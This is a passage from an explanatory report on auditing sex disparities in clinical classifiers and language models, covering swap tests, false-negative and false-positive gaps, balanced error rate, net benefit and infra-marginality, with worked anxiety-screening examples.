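Adding summaries of the outreach workers' notes to the fine-tuned model seemed to help. The average gap between a group's sensitivity and overall sensitivity, across groups defined by sex and race, fell from 7 points to 2. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.6%, a difference of about one person in a test set of this size. When the team also told the model which feature was most predictive, the largest gap rose from 10 points to 47. The groups are too small for either change to be good evidence about a remedy. Duplicating or synthesizing records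 for women, a common response to unbalanced data, brought no consistent improvement.

### What a sex-swap test measures

Audits of large language models often change only the patient's stated sex and check whether the answer changes. This tests whether the model reacts to the stated sex. It does not test whether the model misses cases more often in real women than in real men, and either problem can occur without the other.

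Suppose a model recognizes heart attacks only when the notes mention crushing chest pain, and that 70% of men and 58% of women with heart attacks describe their pain that way. The model's FNR is then 0.30 for men and 0.42 for women. But changing "man" to "woman" in a note doesn't affect the model's output, so it passes the swap test. A model may also react to the stated sex for a good reason. Abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, is more common in men, so a model that ranks it lower for a woman with the same symptoms may be using sound evidence.

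*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports the largest swap test here. The researchers asked five language models to rate the urgency of emergency cases on a five-level scale used by triage nurses. The cases combined real data from the Boston hospital, such as vital signs and the main complaint, with invented first names. For 9,346 cases, the researchers made a second version with the other sex and a matching name. They also ran every pair with name, age and sex removed.

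| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Same, with name, age and sex removed | Pairs with the woman rated less urgent, per pair with the man rated less urgent (95% interval) | Net effect, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4% against women |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7% against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5% against women |
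| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 0.5% against men |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 1.8% against men |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation, because each rated the two versions of a case differently in more than 5% of pairs. The third column casts doubt on this. With name, age and sex removed, the two versions should be identical, so any remaining disagreement is presumably random. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron rated these identical versions differently about as often as versions that differed in sex, or more often. The researchers measured random variation directly, by running 500 cases twice, but only for Gemini, the most consistent of the five.

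The direction of the changes is better evidence, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing it. By that test, DeepSeek and Gemini rated women as less urgent, and Nemotron rated men as slightly less urgent. The ratio alone can mislead here too. Gemini's ratio of 1.34 is much further from parity than Nemotron's 0.92, but their net effects (last column) are about the same size because Nemotron changed its rating much more often. DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in only 10.

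Even these results are not FNR gaps, because when a model rates a woman as less urgent than an otherwise identical man, either rating could be correct. The study comes closest to counting missed cases among patients whom nurses had placed in the most urgent category, since any lower rating is too low by the nurses' standard. Among these patients, Gemini rated the woman as less urgent in 75 pairs and the man as less urgent in 37. Without a matching count of patients rated too urgent, these figures cannot show whether Gemini also raised fewer false alarms for women.

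Telling DeepSeek to ignore demographics only lowered its ratio from 2.15 to 2.12. Removing name, age and sex brought the ratio to 1.00, but that result is close to guaranteed when the two versions are identical. It does not show that the model would recognize serious illness equally well in real women and men, whose symptoms and histories may differ. Removing these details also lowered DeepSeek's agreement with the nurses from 0.54 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect, perhaps because age is medically relevant.

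Chaturvedi and colleagues provide a small test of the same remedy on real patients. They ran a version of Llama without fine-tuning, with and without demographic details in its instructions. On the Boston notes, its FNR was 4 points higher for women with those details and 7 points higher without them. The FPR gap, calculated as before, was about +2 points with the details and −1 without them. The result without the details matches the anxiety study's pattern of more missed women and no extra false alarms, but the test set is so small that a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

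Swap tests on real notes have the same limits. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) made male and female versions of the notes of 50 Boston patients with cardiovascular disease. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times per version and recorded how high the correct one ranked.

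The ranking differed significantly by sex for 11 of the 50 patients. The model did worse with the female version in eight of these and better in three. For a patient with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, the model ranked the correct diagnosis 9.1 on average in the female version and 6.2 in the male. For a patient with coronary artery disease, the ranks were 3.06 and 3.03, a difference with no practical importance. In four of the 11 cases, the model also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman. Krieger and colleagues note that this error is well documented among clinicians.

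These differences may each be real for the patient concerned, but they are weak evidence of a general bias against women. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. Because every patient in the sample had cardiovascular disease, the study also could not measure false alarms.

### How common is the pattern?

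Five of these studies checked predictions for real people against a recorded outcome and compared the results by sex. Three of them report both error rates or give enough data to calculate them. The Australian model missed a slightly smaller share of women than of men. The anorexia classifier probably made both errors more often for women, and most of the diabetes models did at least as well for women as for men on both. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, the X-ray audit mentioned earlier, found the reverse of the anxiety study's pattern, with no clear gap in sensitivity but more false alarms for women. The gap in false-positive rates is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 15 percentage points.

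The anxiety study therefore remains the best example of the pattern by sex in a text classifier, but there is no good basis for calling it typical and not much for calling it rare. Detecting a gap as large as the anxiety study's takes about 460 cases of each sex. None of the three text studies had that many, so any of them could have missed such a gap. The Australian study had 48 women and 101 men who inject drugs, the anorexia study had 127 women and 50 men with signs of the disorder, and the larger of the two diabetes test sets had 356 patients with diabetes in all.

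Many researchers have not checked whether their models miss more women. Solans Noguero and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Straw and Callison-Burch of 52 articles on language processing in mental health, none of which broke down a model's results by demographic group. Young and Matthews cite a more recent review of 24 studies of medical language models in which 93.7% reported gender bias. We can't tell from that figure how often classifiers miss more women, because "bias" in this literature includes changed answers in swap tests and skewed portrayals of patients as well as unequal error rates. Researchers may also be more likely to publish when they find a disparity.

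The study of children's emergency visits is the only one of the five that probably has enough cases to detect such a gap. It tested its classifiers on 3,104 visits, of which roughly 1,400 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A two-by-two table for each sex at the study's threshold of 0.5 would show whether the classifier that used notes still missed more boys or girls, and whether it wrongly flagged more of either sex.

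## When is a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm?

For most conditions, missing one patient does more harm than wrongly flagging one. But patients without the condition usually outnumber those with it, so false alarms can still do more harm in total. An auditor can weigh the two errors by calculating the expected harm per patient. If a share p of a group has the condition,

**expected harm = cost of a miss × p × FNR + cost of a false alarm × (1 − p) × FPR**

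Van Calster and colleagues call this quantity the expected cost, where "cost" means any harm, not only money. The cost ratio, k, is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. In the invented example, the harm to the 1,000 girls equals that of 84k + 240 false alarms, and the harm to the 1,000 boys equals that of 36k + 264 false alarms.

Among girls, missed anxiety diagnoses do more total harm than false alarms if one missed diagnosis is more than 2.9 times as harmful as one false alarm. The threshold for boys is 7.3, mainly because fewer boys have anxiety. If a missed diagnosis is five times as harmful as a false alarm, missed diagnoses would be the larger problem for girls and false alarms the larger problem for boys.

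Expected harm is not a measure of fairness, since a group with more sick patients suffers more misses even when its error rates are the same. To isolate the effect of unequal error rates, an auditor can compare the harm to girls with what it would be at the boys' rates:

**extra harm per girl = cost of a miss × p × FNR gap + cost of a false alarm × (1 − p) × FPR gap**

Here p is the prevalence among girls. If both gaps are positive, or one is positive and the other is zero, girls are worse off regardless of the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm. In the invented example the FPR gap is zero, so girls have 24 additional misses per 1,000 with no offsetting reduction in false alarms. The relative harm of the two errors determines who is worse off only when the gaps have opposite signs, as they did at three of the five ages in the pediatric anxiety study.

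The table below applies that study's gaps to a clinic where 10% of girls have anxiety. Girls are worse off than they would be at the boys' error rates if the ratio of the harm from a missed diagnosis to the harm from a false alarm is above the value in the last column.

| Age | Additional misses per 1,000 girls | Additional false alarms per 1,000 girls | Girls are worse off if a miss equals more than |
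|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | −81 | 6.2 false alarms |
| 8 | 4 | 27 | 0 (at any ratio) |
| 10 | 8 | 126 | 0 (at any ratio) |
| 12 | 8 | −108 | 13.5 false alarms |
| 15 | 13 | −18 | 1.4 false alarms |

With the gaps averaged over all five ages, girls come out worse if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the low end of the confidence interval for the FPR gap, this break-even ratio would be about 14.

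### The cost ratio implied by BER

The balanced error rate (BER) has no costs in its formula, but a plain average of FNR and FPR implies a cost ratio all the same. BER is proportional to expected harm only if both error rates have the same weight in the harm formula, which requires

**cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p) / p**

This follows from a more general result in Menon and Williamson's *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). They define a cost-sensitive error, p(1 − c) × FNR + (1 − p)c × FPR, where c, between 0 and 1, sets the relative costs of the two errors. When c equals the prevalence p, both weights become p(1 − p), and the error is a multiple of BER.

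In the invented example, 20% of girls and 12% of boys have anxiety. Anyone who judges the classifier by BER therefore treats a missed diagnosis as being as bad as 4 false alarms for girls and about 7 for boys. This difference arises only because anxiety is less common among the boys, and the harm of untreated anxiety does not justify it.

The 4-to-1 ratio is also why the BER ratio was 1.00 in the earlier cancellation example, where 96 avoided false alarms offset 24 additional missed girls. If a missed girl is as bad as nine false alarms, the girls are worse off by the equivalent of 24 × 9 − 96 = 120 false alarms per 1,000.

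In a matched sample like the anxiety study's, the prevalence p is 0.5, so BER counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad for both sexes. In a clinic where 10% of children have anxiety, the same BER would count a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The relevant prevalence is the one among the patients a hospital will use the classifier on.

BER gives misses too little weight when a miss is more than (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the prevalence of the condition. This is most likely when the condition is common. In the ovarian tumor data that Van Calster and colleagues analyze, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumor, so BER treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 1.1 unnecessary operations. The recommended threshold of 10% implies that a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations.

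When the condition is rare, BER is likely to make the opposite error and give misses too much weight. At a prevalence of 1%, it counts one miss as 99 false alarms. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Washton and Toma, 2026) provides a less extreme example. It uses survey answers to predict whether people had ever misused prescription opioids, and counts one miss as three false alarms. Because 11.7% of the respondents had misused opioids, BER would count one miss as about 7.5 false alarms.

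An auditor who has chosen a cost ratio k can use a weighted average instead of a plain one. The weight on FNR is kp / (kp + 1 − p), which is 0.69 for girls in the invented example if k is 9. Applying that weight to both sexes in the cancellation example raises the ratio from 1.00 to 1.15. The weighted ratio shows that girls are worse off, but it would still pass a limit of 1.25, so the auditor still needs to examine the two gaps separately.

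### Net benefit and the choice of threshold

Few hospitals write down a cost ratio, but any hospital that chooses a threshold on medical grounds has implicitly chosen one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out the reasoning. Treating a patient is worthwhile if the probability of disease times the benefit of treating a sick patient exceeds the probability of no disease times the harm of treating a healthy one. At the threshold t the two sides are equal, so

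t × benefit = (1 − t) × harm

When the classifier misses a case, the patient loses the benefit of having it caught. At a threshold of t, a missed case is therefore (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 9 at a threshold of 10%, 4 at 20% and 1 at 50%. If the scores are true probabilities, the anxiety study's threshold of 0.5 implies that missing a child with anxiety is no worse than wrongly flagging one without it.

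Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract the harm of false alarms from the benefit of the cases found. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula as

**net benefit = p × (1 − FNR) − (1 − p) × FPR × t / (1 − t)**

Net benefit is calculated like the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the threshold sets the exchange rate between them. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. Net benefit also equals the prevalence minus the expected harm, measured in missed cases, so the classifier with the least expected harm has the highest net benefit.

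The table below gives the invented classifier's net benefit at thresholds of 10% and 25%, which imply that a missed diagnosis is 9 and 3 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. Changing the threshold would normally change FNR and FPR too, but here they stay fixed, as they would for a test that only returns positive or negative.

| | Girls, 10% | Boys, 10% | Girls, 25% | Boys, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
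| Use the classifier | 0.089 | 0.055 | 0.036 | −0.004 |
| Flag everyone | 0.111 | 0.022 | −0.067 | −0.173 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 10%, a hospital would do better to interview every girl than to use the classifier. Interviewing every girl would add 560 false alarms, but the 84 girls the classifier misses count as 756 false alarms, or nine each. For boys, the classifier is the best of the three options. At 25%, the classifier is worth using for girls, but for boys it is slightly worse than no program, because it raises 264 false alarms and the 84 boys it finds offset only 252 of them.

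Although the classifier misses a larger share of girls with anxiety, net benefit is higher for girls at both thresholds because anxiety is more common in girls. Dividing net benefit by prevalence gives the standardized net benefit, but the 12-point FNR gap almost disappears again. At the 10% threshold, the result is 0.45 for girls and 0.46 for boys. Net benefit helps a hospital decide whether to use a classifier for each sex, but it does not show whether the classifier finds sick girls as reliably as sick boys. If it found both equally reliably, with the girls' FPR unchanged, net benefit for girls would be 0.024 higher at either threshold, equivalent to finding 24 more girls with anxiety per 1,000 girls.

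Matched samples also distort net benefit, because cases are far more common in them than in practice. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls for weighting the patients in such samples. With the anxiety study's average error rates and a threshold of 10%, the net benefit for girls would be 0.255 among the matched children but 0.019 in a clinic where 10% of girls have anxiety.

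Clinicians can reasonably disagree about the threshold. For ovarian surgery, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues translate this range into accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Vickers and colleagues note that a patient with young children may worry more about missing a cancer, and an older patient more about the biopsy. Auditors can address this disagreement by reporting results over a range of thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds from 5% to 30%. An audit that did this for each sex would show whether its conclusion depends on how much worse a missed diagnosis is judged to be than a false alarm.

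### How a worse model can have a better BER

Van Calster and colleagues raise a broader objection to measures such as BER. They check whether 32 performance measures are "proper", meaning that no wrong model can be expected to score better than one that gives every patient's correct probability. Accuracy, balanced accuracy (1 minus BER), sensitivity and specificity are all improper at most of the thresholds that clinicians would choose.

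They demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets in which 30% of people have the condition and the threshold is 10%. The model with the correct probabilities had an average BER of 0.43. A second model, which understated everyone's risk, had a better BER of 0.33. It left people unflagged even when their true risk was as high as 23%, so it avoided many false alarms but missed more cases. This improved its BER, even though a 10% threshold means that a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm. Net benefit was correctly higher for the accurate model, at 0.231 compared with 0.210.

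The same thing happened with real patients when researchers corrected the ovarian tumor model's probabilities, which had underestimated risk in a new group of women. At the 10% threshold, sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. BER worsened from 0.20 to 0.30, while net benefit hardly changed.

The exception is a threshold of 0.5 for accuracy and a threshold equal to the prevalence, p, for balanced accuracy. At the first threshold, a missed diagnosis counts as much as a false alarm, and at the second it counts (1 − p) / p times as much. The two measures already imply these weights. In an audit for sex bias, a developer could therefore improve girls' BER by understating their risk, and the classifier would then miss more of them.

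Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with the observed share of patients who have the condition
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, over a range of thresholds
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), keeps these recommendations and the assessment of classification measures.

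This advice is also a reason not to judge a classifier by FNR alone. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a rule such as "find at least 90% of cases" can require very different thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity, and so produce very different numbers of false alarms per case. They accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptions if researchers report both. That is enough for an auditor, who uses FNR and FPR to see which patients the errors affect and can leave the choice between models to a net-benefit analysis.

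### What a missed child with anxiety loses

The best evidence on how the harm of missing an anxiety diagnosis compares with the harm of a false alarm comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that weighs the benefits and harms of preventive care. USPSTF's *Screening for Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2022) recommends screening everyone aged 8 to 18 who has no diagnosis or recognized symptoms. The panel found with moderate certainty that this screening has a moderate net benefit. It found too little evidence to judge screening for children aged 7 or younger, so its recommendation does not cover the youngest group in the anxiety study.

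A child whose anxiety is missed loses the chance to get effective treatment earlier. USPSTF's *Anxiety in Children and Adolescents*, a fuller text of the same statement, covers 29 randomized trials with 2,805 participants. Children who received cognitive behavioral therapy were 1.9 times as likely to respond (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1) and 2.7 times as likely to recover (1.5 to 4.9) as those who received usual care or were on a waiting list. The USPSTF also links childhood anxiety to later depression, substance abuse and early death, though this does not prove that earlier treatment would prevent these outcomes.

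A missed diagnosis is worse when the treatment is more effective. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Only patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10% should take it. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%, and a missed case would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 9 times.

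A false alarm does much less harm when a clinician interviews the child before anyone decides on treatment. The USPSTF requires such an assessment after every positive screen because questionnaires alone cannot diagnose anxiety. It says false positives can lead to unnecessary referrals, treatment, labeling, worry and stigma, but judges the harms of screening and psychotherapy to be small at most.

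The panel reached this judgment even though false alarms are common. In the studies it reviewed, questionnaires for generalized anxiety disorder produced between 17 and 361 false positives per 1,000 people screened, and those for social anxiety disorder produced between 104 and 254. About 78 in 1,000 American children have any anxiety disorder, so a questionnaire with 254 false positives would raise more than three false alarms for every child with social anxiety it could find. USPSTF did not set a ratio for weighing the two errors, but its recommendation makes sense only if missing one child is as bad as raising several false alarms.

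This evidence is indirect, because USPSTF found no study that compared the benefits or harms of screening with those of not screening. It inferred both from the accuracy of the questionnaires and the results of treatment trials, and most of those trials recruited children through referrals. It also asks for more evidence by sex, so there is no good basis for weighting a missed diagnosis differently for girls and boys. The recommendation dates from 2022. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes the panel's first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 and mentions no change to the 2022 recommendation.

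A miss by a classifier may also do less harm than a miss by a questionnaire. Every child whom the anxiety classifier missed later received a diagnosis, and some clinicians probably suspected anxiety already. For these children, the harm comes from delayed treatment. It is small if a clinician is about to make the diagnosis anyway, and greatest if nobody suspects anxiety.

A missed diagnosis is worse than a false alarm when a flag leads only to an interview with a clinician who has time for it. An auditor of such a program has good reason to prioritize the gap in false-negative rates between women and men.

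### When false alarms do more harm

That conclusion changes if the clinic has too few specialists. In the invented example, the classifier flags 704 of the 2,000 children, of whom 200 have anxiety. If specialists can interview only 200 of the flagged children, chosen at random, they will find about 57 with anxiety. With half as many false alarms, the same 200 interviews would find about 88. A false alarm then does more than take up an hour of a healthy child's time, because it can use up an interview that a child with anxiety needed. Lowering the threshold to catch more girls with anxiety would lengthen the queue, but specialists could still interview only 200 children.

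False alarms also matter more when treatment follows without a careful assessment. In trials of medication for childhood anxiety, the USPSTF found more suicide-related events and other psychiatric side effects among children who took the drugs, although these were rare and the differences were not statistically significant. A healthy child given the drugs would face that risk without the good chance of improvement that a sick child has. If a flag led straight to a prescription, false alarms could plausibly do more total harm than missed diagnoses, even though each missed diagnosis would still be serious.

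In screening for opioid misuse, the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm depends on what a flag is used for. The hospital program described earlier uses flags to recommend a consultation with an addiction specialist. If its scores are calibrated, its 5% threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable when the flag is an offer of help and untreated addiction can be fatal.

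Washton and Toma, who chose a ratio of only 3, also treat the burden of an assessment as the main harm of a false positive. Their ratio doesn't account for the possibility that a record of suspected misuse could lead a clinician to distrust a patient, refuse painkillers or demand drug tests. A patient in severe pain who has never misused opioids would then suffer seriously, and might find it hard to have the suspicion removed from her record.

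One of their classifiers had an accuracy of 86.7% but missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids. Its FPR, calculated from these figures and the prevalence, was about 7%. Among 1,000 people, it would find 45 of the 117 who had misused opioids, miss 72 and wrongly flag about 61. At a cost ratio of 3, these errors would do as much harm as 277 false alarms, with misses causing more than three-quarters of it. Having no classifier would do as much harm as 351 false alarms.

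If a false flag were as harmful as a miss, total harm would be 133 with the classifier and 117 without it. The classifier breaks even when a miss is about 1.4 times as harmful as a false flag, so it does more good than harm when used to offer treatment, but could do more harm than good when used to decide who gets pain relief. For decisions about pain relief, an auditor should prioritize the FPR gap, because the patients most at risk are those the classifier wrongly flags.

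## Does a false-negative gap come from the classifier, the threshold or the patients?

A classifier can miss a larger share of girls than of boys because its threshold is in effect stricter for girls, because it is worse at telling which girls have the condition, or because girls' notes contain less evidence for any model to find. FNR alone cannot separate these causes, but FNR and FPR together give some indication. Judging by both rates, the model in the pediatric anxiety study seems to have been worse at recognizing anxiety in girls at most ages, and its threshold seems to have been in effect stricter for girls at some.

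### Position on the curve and shape of the curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the balance between a classifier's missed cases and false alarms changes with the threshold. To draw one, an auditor lowers the threshold from 1 to 0 and plots sensitivity against FPR at each step. Both rates start near 0, when the classifier flags almost nobody, and reach 1 when it flags everyone. Random flagging gives a straight diagonal line between these two points, and a more informative classifier gives a curve that rises further above the diagonal. AUC is the area under the curve.

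An auditor can distinguish two sources of an FNR gap by drawing separate ROC curves for girls and boys. The curves may be similar, with girls at a stricter point where both sensitivity and FPR are lower. Or the girls' curve may be lower, so that at any FPR the classifier finds a smaller share of girls with the condition than of boys with it.

The earlier bell-curve example, in which all girls' scores were 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys', illustrates the first source. To illustrate the second, suppose the threshold stays the same but only the girls with anxiety score lower, so the girls' two curves are 0.7 standard deviations apart instead of 1.

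| | Boys | Girls, all scores lower | Girls, scores less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| FPR | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity − FPR | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| FPR after lowering the girls' threshold until their FNR is 0.31 | – | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The FNR gap is 11 points in both versions. Lowering the threshold for girls gives them exactly the boys' error rates when all the girls' scores are lower. When the girls' scores are less informative, lowering the threshold raises their FPR to 0.42, and only a better model or better notes could give them the boys' rates.

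Sensitivity minus FPR is the height of a point above the diagonal on an ROC plot, and it is a rough test of which problem a classifier has. It equals 1 − 2 × BER, so BER can help explain an FNR gap once an auditor has found one.

### Two ages in the anxiety study

| | Girls, 12 | Boys, 12 | Girls, 15 | Boys, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| FPR | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
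| Sensitivity − FPR | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

At age 12, the model distinguished patients with anxiety from those without it slightly better among girls than among boys, yet it missed a larger share of the girls who had anxiety. This suggests that the gap comes from the threshold. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, lowering the girls' threshold until their false-positive rate reached the boys' 0.48 would raise their sensitivity to about 0.75, slightly above the boys'.

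At age 15, the FPRs for girls and boys were nearly equal, so a stricter threshold explains little of the FNR gap. A lower threshold would find more girls with anxiety only by wrongly flagging more girls without it. The model itself seems to have been weaker for girls.

The evidence is firmer at age 15 than at age 12, but conclusive at neither. Ive and colleagues tested each model on roughly 850 to 1,280 children, close to the numbers assumed earlier. At that size, the 95% interval for the difference between girls and boys in sensitivity minus FPR is −0.08 to +0.16 at age 12 and −0.22 to about 0 at age 15.

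Judging a curve by one point is also risky because the curve's height above the diagonal changes along it. In the bell-curve example, the boys' curve is 0.38 above the diagonal at the midway threshold but 0.21 at an FPR of 0.05. A group with a very low FPR can therefore seem to have a worse curve than the other group even when the two curves are the same. This matters little at age 15, where the two groups' points are close together, and more at age 12, where their FPRs differ by 12 percentage points. Two curves can also cross, so the model may separate cases from non-cases better among girls at one threshold and among boys at another.

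Averaged over all five ages, the value was 0.08 lower for girls (interval 0.03 to 0.13), and it was lower at every age except 12. Under the bell-curve assumption, the average FNR gap would still be about 9 points if girls had the boys' FPR at every age. Stricter treatment of girls widened the gap at some ages, and looser treatment narrowed it at others. On average, the weaker curve for girls accounts for nearly all of the gap.

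In other classifiers, the gap may come mainly from the threshold. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined the detection of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Sensitivity differed significantly in 6 of 17 subgroups, but only one subgroup in all the experiments had a significantly different AUC. Some of the other subgroups may have had real AUC differences that were too small to detect.

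### How one threshold can be stricter for one group

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues audited X-ray programs and found more missed disease and fewer false alarms in underserved groups. They argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the pattern had to be selective under-diagnosis.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, offered another explanation. If disease is less common in one group, a classifier may give that group lower scores, and a single threshold will then miss more of its sick members and wrongly flag fewer of its healthy ones. The audit had found the most missed disease among young patients. In one of the datasets, 14% to 21% of X-rays from younger women showed no disease, depending on race, compared with 7% to 9% from women over 40.

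*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by resampling the test data to balance race, age and disease prevalence. The differences in error rates shrank but did not disappear, so differences between the patient groups explain only part of the pattern.

The matching in the anxiety study rules out prevalence as the reason 12-year-old girls were treated more strictly, but scores can also be too low for one group if the model omits a relevant characteristic. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from diabetes screening. Asian Americans are more likely to have diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that omits race understates their risk. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a threshold of 3% for Asian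 patients and 1% for white patients. Similarly, if girls were more likely to have anxiety than boys with similar notes, a model that omitted sex would understate girls' risk, and the same threshold would be stricter for them.

### Accurate scores, one threshold and unequal error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates do not necessarily mean a model or its threshold is at fault, because accurate predictions produce unequal rates whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups.

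Suppose a classifier gives every child one of three scores, 0.05, 0.15 or 0.60. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both sexes, and the hospital flags every child who scores at least 0.20.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.05 (with anxiety) | 300 (15) | 700 (35) |
| Score 0.15 (with anxiety) | 500 (75) | 100 (15) |
| Score 0.60 (with anxiety) | 200 (120) | 200 (120) |
| All with anxiety | 210 | 170 |
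| – missed | 90 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| FNR | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The FNR gap is 14 points and the FPRs are equal, much like the average pattern in the anxiety study. Yet every girl gets the same decision as a boy with the same risk. The gap arises because many more girls than boys have a score just below the threshold.

To give girls the boys' FNR, the hospital would have to flag about 188 of the 500 girls with a score of 0.15. That would find 28 more girls with anxiety but wrongly flag 160 without it. A threshold of 0.20 implies that a miss is as bad as four false alarms, so by the hospital's own standard the change would do more harm than good. The change would also treat these girls differently from boys with the same score.

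Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a hospital applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats patients at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also include patients far from the threshold, so they depend on how many patients there are at each level of risk. The problem first arose in tests for human discrimination. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make a standard test for bias misleading in practice.

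The diabetes example shows the same effect in real data, even with a model that includes race. At a threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. These false-positive rates differ because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%).

A group can also have a higher error rate without having less informative scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher FPR. When the researchers made the scores for Black defendants less informative, the FPRs became equal only once that group's AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

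The objection is a sound warning against treating every gap as proof of bias. But it treats the distribution of risk as fixed, when it depends on the information the model uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this with the example of a bank that scores applicants only by zip code. The scores may be perfectly calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas where many people default.

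Girls with thin notes could be in a similar position. Suppose that fuller notes would divide the 500 girls with a score of 0.15 into 100 with a risk of 0.55 and 400 with a risk of 0.05. The new scores would also be calibrated, but the hospital would find 55 more girls with anxiety and raise 45 more false alarms. The girls' FNR would fall from 0.43 to 0.17. Calibration therefore cannot show whether so many girls have middling scores because their risk is middling or because their notes lack the information that would separate high-risk girls from low-risk ones.

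### When even the best predictor has a gap

Pfohl and colleagues asked which differences between groups lead to unequal performance even with the best possible model, which predicts each patient's true probability of the condition given the information it receives. They describe four basic settings, which the table below applies to notes about anxiety.

| Setting | What differs between girls and boys | What is the same | Does the best predictor guarantee equal error rates? |
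|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of note is | The chance of anxiety, given the notes | No |
| Outcome shift | The chance of anxiety, given the notes | How common each kind of note is | No |
| Label shift | The prevalence of anxiety | The notes of children with anxiety, and of those without it | Only if the model does not use sex |
| Presentation shift | The notes of children with anxiety, of those without it, or both | The prevalence of anxiety | No |

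The first two settings suit information that affects the risk of a condition, such as family history, and the other two suit information that results from the condition, such as symptoms. Under label shift, girls and boys with anxiety have the same kinds of notes, so a model that ignores sex gives them the same range of scores and misses the same share of each. In every other setting, the best predictor will usually have unequal error rates for the two sexes, however much data a developer collects.

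Presentation shift fits the anxiety study best, since the matching made prevalence equal but the notes still differed between the sexes. Suppose clinicians mention worry in the notes of 70% of boys with anxiety but only 55% of girls with anxiety, because they more often record girls' symptoms as stomach aches or headaches. Suppose they also mention worry for 30% of children of either sex without anxiety, and the notes contain no other clue. If half of each sex has anxiety, the true probabilities of anxiety are as follows.

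| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of anxiety if the notes mention worry | 55 / 85 = 0.65 | 70 / 100 = 0.70 |
| Probability of anxiety if they do not | 45 / 115 = 0.39 | 30 / 100 = 0.30 |
| FNR at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
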